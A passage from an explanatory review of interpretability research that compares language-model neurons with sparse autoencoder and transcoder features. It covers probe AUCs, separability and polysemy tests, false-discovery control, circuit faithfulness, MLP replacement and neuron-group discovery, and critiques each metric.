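Shabalin and Piotrowski added a comparison between neurons and transcoder features, using the same 113 tasks and eight models. With one unit per probe, neurons did at least as well on average in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, single neurons averaged an AUC of 0.883 and single transcoder features 0.843. Neurons scored higher by more than 0.005 on 79 tasks, and transcoder features did so on 15. With 16 units, neurons averaged 0.925 and transcoder features 0.911. The transcoder had about 32,000 features and each layer had 28,672 signed neurons, so the neurons' higher scores didn't come from having more candidates to choose from.

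However, the neurons apparently kept their weak activations in this test, while a learned feature outputs exactly zero on most text. When a feature outputs zero on both texts in a pair, the AUC counts the pair as a tie. A neuron whose weak activations are slightly informative does better than that, even if nobody would say it represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which makes both sets of averages somewhat too high.

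### High scores from units with other jobs

A unit can score well on a concept it doesn't represent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a learned feature that picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, although it seems to fire on strings of numbers. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. It fires mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a period.

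A third feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. Testing only in English couldn't have shown that the feature responds to living rooms only in some languages.

Shabalin and Piotrowski showed the problem on a larger scale. They tested 1,500 more two-word phrases, because transcoders had consistently beaten neurons only on tasks about two-word phrases. For each phrase, they used 1,600 texts containing the phrase, 800 containing only its first word and 800 containing only its second. They then searched a large collection of web pages for the text that most strongly activated the chosen unit, and checked whether it contained the phrase.

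| Units | AUC with one unit, by layer | Strongest activation contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, expert neurons | 0.87–0.96 | 20.1% |

The AUC is a poor guide to whether a unit is dedicated to the phrase. Qwen's neurons have AUCs about as high as those of Gemma 4's expert neurons, or higher, but match the phrase far less often. An ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen had nearly the same AUC as the Matryoshka version, yet only 2.6 percent of its chosen features matched. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neuron probes on these phrases, about what eight Gemma 3 neurons achieve together. A researcher who saw only that AUC would probably conclude that the neurons represent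 the phrases.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "social security", below 1 on either word without the other, and 6 on certain fragments of German. The test contains no German, so the neuron gets a perfect AUC of 1. But it activates most strongly on those German fragments, so someone who saw it fire couldn't conclude that the text was about social security.

Two-word phrases give clear evidence that a dictionary can isolate some things that no single neuron does. They are also an especially favorable case for a dictionary, because there are far too many phrases for each to have its own neuron, and only one can end at a given token, so phrases can share neurons without much interference. The result for Gemma 4 suggests that more neurons help, since each of its layers has about 90,000 expert neurons, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B.

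A match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it concerns only the strongest activation. The feature could still respond to other things at lower strengths.

### Comparing a unit's activations across concepts

A probe tests one concept at a time. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared each unit's activations on several concepts at once. For *c* concepts, they estimated the distribution of the unit's activations on each one, *f*₁ to *f*_c, and averaged these distributions to get *M*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

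JSD = *H*(*M*) − (1/*c*) Σᵢ *H*(*f*ᵢ)

where *H* is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The unit's concept separability score is √(JSD / log₂ *c*). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a unit is either on or off, and is on for 80 percent of sports articles and 20 percent of business articles. It is on half the time when averaged over both topics, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Each topic's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 0.28 and the score, its square root, is 0.53.

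The researchers averaged this score over all the units in a layer. They used Gemma-2-2B and a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with five sets of labels. These are the results for four of them:

| Units | Parts of speech (4 concepts) | News topics (4) | Emotions (6) | Encyclopedia categories (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no SAE | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| 16,000 entries, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 |
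| 16,000 entries, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 |
| 65,000 entries, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 |
| 65,000 entries, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek distillation, no SAE | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek distillation, SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 |

Every SAE scores higher than the model it describes. Among Gemma's SAEs of the same size, the one with fewer active features always scores higher, and the large, sparse SAE has the highest scores of all. Fereidouni and colleagues also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech. About 38 percent of the listed units in Gemma itself were on all four lists, and the share was still about 18 percent in the smaller SAE.

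The baseline is weak because the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, not hidden units of an MLP block. We therefore can't tell from the results whether learned features separate concepts better than MLP neurons do.

Separability is also different from monosemanticity. A unit with an activation of 10 on sports, 20 on business, 30 on science and 40 on world news would score 1, although it responds to all four topics. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic because the topic can be identified from its activation strength, but this works only when the text is about one of those four topics.

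The formula can also give a low score to a unit that responds to a single concept. If not firing counts as an activation of zero, a unit that fires at one fixed strength on one of the 14 encyclopedia categories, and never on the others, scores 0.31. The researchers avoid this by giving a score of 1 to any unit active on only one concept. Under that rule, a feature that fired once in the whole dataset would also score 1. Large, sparse dictionaries tend to have more rarely firing features, so the rule may account for part of their advantage.

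### Different senses of one word

Words with several meanings are a harder test, because the spelling alone doesn't reveal the concept. Ait Hou and Hwa found that many neurons and some learned features respond to a word whatever it means. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs for GPT-2 small have different features for different senses of a word.

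The test used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as with a "space" between teeth and an open "space" in the jungle. In the other half, the meaning differs, as when "space" refers to a gap between teeth in one sentence and outer space in the other. The test compared which learned feature was most active on the word in each sentence. A good dictionary should give the same feature when the meaning is the same and different features when it isn't.

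Larger dictionaries were more accurate, but the improvement leveled off at about 64 entries per dimension, or 49,152 entries. SAEs trained on layers from about the sixth on were more likely to give different features for different meanings. For the sentence about outer space, the most active feature promoted words like "flight" and "gravity". For the sentence about teeth, it promoted "Layout" and "occupied", although "shuttle" ranked high for both.

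The researchers warn against relying on specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that get different features. An SAE that chose features at random would almost always choose two different ones, so its specificity would be nearly perfect. But it would fail on almost all same-meaning pairs, so its accuracy would be about 50 percent.

They consider F1, which combines precision and recall, a safer measure. By F1, ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the newer designs were meant to improve on ReLU. But F1 can also reward a dictionary that doesn't distinguish meanings. A dictionary with one feature per spelling would give the same feature for every pair, so it would have 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision, for an F1 of 0.67. The random SAE would have an F1 near zero, although it doesn't distinguish meanings either. The ranking may therefore partly reflect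 how often each type of SAE reuses a feature.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared the SAEs' feature vectors with the model's own activations. The activation vectors for a word's two senses were close together, while the feature vectors were further apart. This is weak evidence that the SAEs separate meanings, since sparse vectors can be far apart just because they share few active entries. The evidence would be more convincing if the feature vectors for two uses of a word with the same meaning stayed close together.

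### False discoveries

The more units a researcher tests, the more will match a concept by chance. If one unit in 1,000 passes a test by chance, a layer of 10,000 neurons produces about 10 false hits and a dictionary of 100,000 learned features produces about 100. A study that counts how many units track a concept is therefore biased toward the dictionary.

Luck has less effect on the best score. With 100 texts that contain a concept and 100 that don't, the best of 10,000 unrelated units would have an AUC of about 0.66 by chance, and the best of 100,000 about 0.68. Testing the chosen unit on new texts removes the effect of luck but not of shortcuts like the final period in ChatGPT's writing, because the new texts usually contain the same shortcuts.

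A researcher may want a list of all the features related to a concept. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the share of false entries on such a list. Each feature gets an artificial copy, its knockoff, that correlates with the other features in the same way. The copies are random and made without using the labels, so they can't contain any information about the concept beyond what the real features provide.

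A classifier then receives both the real features and the copies. For each feature, the difference between the size of its weight and the size of its knockoff's weight is

*W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of the knockoff|

For a useless feature, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have *W* at or above *t*. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 percent, the method uses the smallest *t* for which

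(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 entries, trained on Pythia-70M, using movie reviews labeled as positive or negative. Of these, 129 features passed the threshold of 0.158, and we should expect no more than about 13 of them to be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The second half of this conclusion is too strong, because a feature can fail the test if its effect is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences or if the classifier relied on a similar feature instead. The guarantee also depends on a good model of how the features are distributed. The study used a bell-shaped distribution, which fits badly when a feature is zero on most inputs.

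A feature that passes isn't necessarily monosemantic either. The feature with the highest *W* was active on 74 percent of the sentences, so it probably doesn't represent one specific kind of opinion. The study didn't test neurons, but the same procedure would work on them and allow a fairer count of the neurons and features related to a concept.

### Polysemanticity that remains in dictionaries

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a good average over all entries in a dictionary can hide problems in the few that matter most. They want learned features to be "atomic interpretable units" that together cover the model's concepts and match them one-to-one.

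They measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. Dominance is very uneven. In the typical SAE, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8 percent of the activation, even though the dictionaries contain thousands of features.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. A judge model used an explanation of each feature to rank three passages, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activations. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest.

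The 2.3-point gap is small, but it was larger for some designs. In BatchTopK SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5 percent and the least dominant quarter 69.9 percent. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. The average gap persisted when Zhang and Wang matched features by how often they fire, and when they used different language models as explainer and judge.

A low explanation score doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic. More relevant evidence comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, which required no language model. In these SAEs too, the dominant features were less likely to fire for only one concept.

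Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, meaning features with a decoder similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active feature. Some of these duplicates split one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but in the test the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations tended to raise the score of the same next token.

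In sharding, a dictionary splits a concept among several features by context. A probe limited to one of these features will miss most cases of the concept, even if each feature is easy to explain. Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, is a different problem with a similar effect on tests with labelled concepts.

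## Tests by intervention: what the model uses

A neuron could fire on every French passage and on nothing else without affecting any prediction. Its activation matters only if later parts of the network respond to the vector it adds to the residual stream. Suppose the stream had three coordinates, the neuron's output vector was (0, 0, 1), and every later layer read only the first two. The neuron would be easy to interpret, and a probe for French would score well with it, but the model would never use it. The same can happen with a learned feature.

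Researchers test whether a model uses a unit by ablating it, which means setting its activation either to zero or to its average. If a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, later layers may depend on its constant contribution, so setting it to zero could disrupt them even if the small variations carry no information. Setting it to its average, about 5, removes only the variations.

A harmless ablation is harder to interpret than a damaging one. If two neurons have the same function and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the model's predictions. Researchers therefore usually ablate whole groups of units.

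### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a set of units, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of some behavior. Arora and colleagues studied circuits for subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and the gap between the two scores, *m*, measures how well it does. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

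faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

If the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.9.

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without it. A circuit that included only one of two interchangeable neurons could have high faithfulness, but its completeness would be well above 0 because the model would still produce the right verb using the other neuron.

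Both measures use averages over many sentences, so a circuit that makes the gap too large on some sentences and too small on others can still have a faithfulness of 1. They also compare only two verbs, so a circuit could preserve the gap between "are" and "is" while making some third word more likely than either.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues found that circuits made of SAE features were far smaller than circuits made of neurons on this task. This looked like strong evidence for dictionaries because it concerned what the model uses as well as what people can read. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of sentence, and traced much of the gap to how neurons were defined and how the important ones were found. For each kind of sentence, they chose circuits using 300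 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

The earlier work had counted each coordinate of the MLP's output as a neuron, which makes circuits about a hundred times larger than counting hidden units does. For example, if a layer has only one active hidden unit, with an activation of 3 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the layer's output is (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5). A circuit made of output coordinates needs all four to include what that one hidden unit contributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, each output vector has 4,096 coordinates. Circuits made of hidden units were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

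The rest of the gap came from the way researchers pick neurons. Ablating the model's 458,752 neurons one at a time would take that many runs per sentence, so they estimate the effects from gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which *m* changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the neuron's activations on "The parents" and "The parent" gives an estimate of how much the neuron contributes, but a rough one, because the gradient itself changes as the activation does. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Here it took ten backward passes through the model, and its results can be noisy in deep models.

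The alternative, RelP, freezes the parts of the model that make the gradient change. It holds the attention pattern, the normalization scale and the sigmoid factor in each Swish function at their values for the input sentence. The remaining computation is nearly linear, so one backward pass is enough.

Gated neurons need one more correction. With the Swish fraction *s* frozen, the activation is *h* = *s* × *g* × *u*, and both *g* and *u* depend on the residual stream. If each gets credit according to its gradient, the total is

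*g* × ∂*h*/∂*g* + *u* × ∂*h*/∂*u* = 2*h*

A neuron with *g* = 3 and *u* = 2 has an activation of about 5.7, but this method would assign it 11.4 units of credit. RelP halves the gradient at each such product, so the credit adds up to the activation.

Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to choose neurons, then tested the chosen circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the gap with SAE features. They also found that neurons were competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

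The result removes one argument for dictionaries, but it covers a narrow case. Agreement is a very common behavior with two possible answers, and the test sentences follow fixed templates. A model might handle rarer behaviors with many neurons that each contribute a little.

### A circuit for the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues also traced a multi-step behavior. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that substantially affected the answer. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for naming a capital and one for saying "Austin". An earlier study had used a type of transcoder to find the same six kinds of step in a different model.

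The researchers checked the labels by changing the activations of one group at a time. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer in ways that fit the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

This is good evidence that the model uses those 23 neurons roughly as described. It is much weaker evidence about the other 234, since the researchers chose the 23 partly because they were easy to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons automatically.

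### The error an SAE leaves behind

In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues also let SAE circuits include the error term, the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct, whenever its estimated effect was large enough. An SAE circuit can therefore look small and faithful partly because it contains a vector of 4,096 numbers that nobody has interpreted.

If researchers leave the error out, the model gets worse. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher now at Goodfire, estimated the damage by the computing power needed to train a new model that predicts text as well as the damaged one. Inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for OpenAI's 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4. These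 are rough extrapolations, and newer dictionaries may do better. But tracing a circuit through several layers requires an SAE at each one, which could increase the damage.

A common way to report the damage makes it look small:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with the whole stream ablated − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with an SAE inserted, and would rise to 13 if the residual stream were wiped out instead. The SAE has recovered 91 percent of the loss, even though the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen from 13.5 percent to 5 percent. The score is high mainly because wiping out the stream raises the loss so much.

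Using neurons avoids this error only if researchers keep all of them. Studying only the strongest activations also discards information, although Tigges and colleagues found that removing most of a model's weak activations did little harm.

### Replacing an MLP block

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of approximation directly. They replaced the output of an MLP block in Gemma 3 4B either with a transcoder's prediction or with the summed output of only the block's most active neurons, counting each sign separately. They then measured two things. One was the fraction of the variance in the block's output that the replacement failed to explain. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original predictions *p* and the new predictions *q*:

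KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it is zero if the predictions are identical.

At first the neurons scored badly on both measures. Their unexplained fraction was above 1, so they did worse than always outputting the block's average would. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix to correct the summed output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although they still reconstructed the block's output much less accurately. The same pattern appeared in other models. Adding more trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

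A replacement can have a lower squared error than another and still change the model's predictions more, because some errors hardly affect later layers. Suppose a block's output is (3, 4) and later layers use only the first coordinate. A replacement that outputs (3, 0) leaves the predictions unchanged despite a squared error of 16, while one that outputs (2, 4) changes them with a squared error of only 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior.

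The correction makes this a less direct test of the original neurons. The correction is a matrix, so each neuron still adds its activation times one fixed vector, but that vector is no longer the one from the original model. The matrix has about 6.6 million weights, and the researchers trained it partly to reduce KL divergence, while a transcoder normally learns only to reproduce the block's output. The neurons' advantage would be more convincing if it held against transcoders with the same correction.

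Attribution graphs map how units influence one another and the final prediction on a single prompt. A graph's replacement score measures how much of this influence passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also scored higher than neurons on this test, but TopK transcoders did not.

It is less clear that models use the very specific features that transcoders are best at, such as those for two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the original model represents these features. The evidence is stronger for some features that match a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of transcoder features that match known addition neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

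### Neuron groups found without choosing a behavior

Researchers have to choose a behavior before they can trace its circuit, and they may favor behaviors that happen to depend on few neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) avoided this risk in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* by first searching for groups of neurons and then working out what each group does.

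Researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer most influenced the predicted next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then used a clustering program to divide the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

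They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests:

- Setting the group's neurons in those layers to zero changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting nearly all the neurons in those layers to zero also changes it by at least 0.7. Without this test, any group would seem sufficient in layers that do nothing for the prompt.
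- Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in those layers changes the prediction by at most 0.2.

The tests always leave in place a few "always on" neurons, which are among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts.

One group contains six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Before any change, the model's top choice had an average probability of 0.57.

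| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top choice's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers have 86,016 neurons in total, so ten neurons accounted for nearly all of the layers' effect on these predictions. Removing only the six harmed the predictions even more than removing almost everything, possibly because the remaining neurons then made words that don't fit after "an" more likely.

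Ablating the six neurons one at a time would have hidden their importance, because they can largely substitute for one another. In a smaller test on 100 prompts, again with the layers' other neurons removed, the KL divergence was 4.56 without the group and 0.68 with only its neuron from layer 14. Yet removing that neuron, or any other single member, from the full group made almost no difference. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In one that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

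The search found thousands of groups, whose functions include closing parentheses, completing phrases such as "each other", and addition. But a group could explain at least one layer on only 10.3 percent of the new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. A single group explained at least 12 of the model's 32 layers on 3.3 percent of prompts. Groups of no more than 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7 percent of prompts.

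Even these prompts are only partly explained, because every layer outside the tested set keeps all its neurons. Many of the groups also do fairly simple things. A language model classed 42 percent of the groups from one clustering run as completing common phrases and 20 percent as suppressing particular tokens. Groups for retrieval and computation accounted for only 2.9 percent of the prompts that that run's groups explained.

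Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model gains most from dedicating neurons to computations it needs often and that require a precise answer. This fits results from toy networks, where the most important features had their own neurons while other features shared neurons. But the search is also more likely to find common behaviors, so finding many of them among the groups is weak evidence for the idea.

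Explaining the remaining 90 percent of prompts may not require a dictionary. The method analyzes only the last token of each prompt, and each clustering run assigns a neuron to just one group, although a neuron may take part in several computations. It also needs enough examples of a behavior to detect that the same neurons keep appearing together. To find out whether dictionaries explain more, researchers would have to run the same three tests on groups of learned features, with the SAE's error term removed.

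### Steering with neurons and with trained directions

Researchers can also steer a model, by changing a unit's activation or adding a direction to the residual stream, to see whether its behavior changes as expected. Arora and colleagues rescaled one "say a capital" neuron, and on most of 50 questions they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do, without labeled examples or a dictionary. This makes neurons a practical choice, but prompting can work better than any of these methods, and how well SAE features steer depends heavily on how researchers select them. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model normally uses a unit for that purpose. Hewitt showed that a direction's effect can change with its strength, so a result at one strength can't establish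 what the direction means. Rescaling a neuron within its usual range is safer evidence than adding a large vector that the model would never produce on its own.

### Which unit is better for what

Which unit is better depends on the criterion. On subject-verb agreement, neurons and SAE features give circuits of about the same size, but neurons need no extra training. Neurons also preserve the model's predictions best in the replacement test, provided they have a trained correction. Transcoders are clearly better at reproducing a layer's output.

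Someone who wants to explain a particular prediction should care more about KL divergence than about reconstruction. The choice is less obvious for a safety audit, because KL divergence is averaged over ordinary text, and a replacement could score well while losing something that matters only in rare situations. Better reconstruction might preserve it, but SAEs can reconstruct most of an activation vector and still miss rare features.

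For specific phrases, transcoder features are still more selective than neurons. To test whether they are also better units of the model's computation, researchers could remove the part of an MLP's output that corresponds to the "social security" feature and see how the model's next-token predictions change. If this changed predictions about social security much more than removing an equally large part in a random direction, and left other predictions unchanged, the model would be using something that no single neuron represents.
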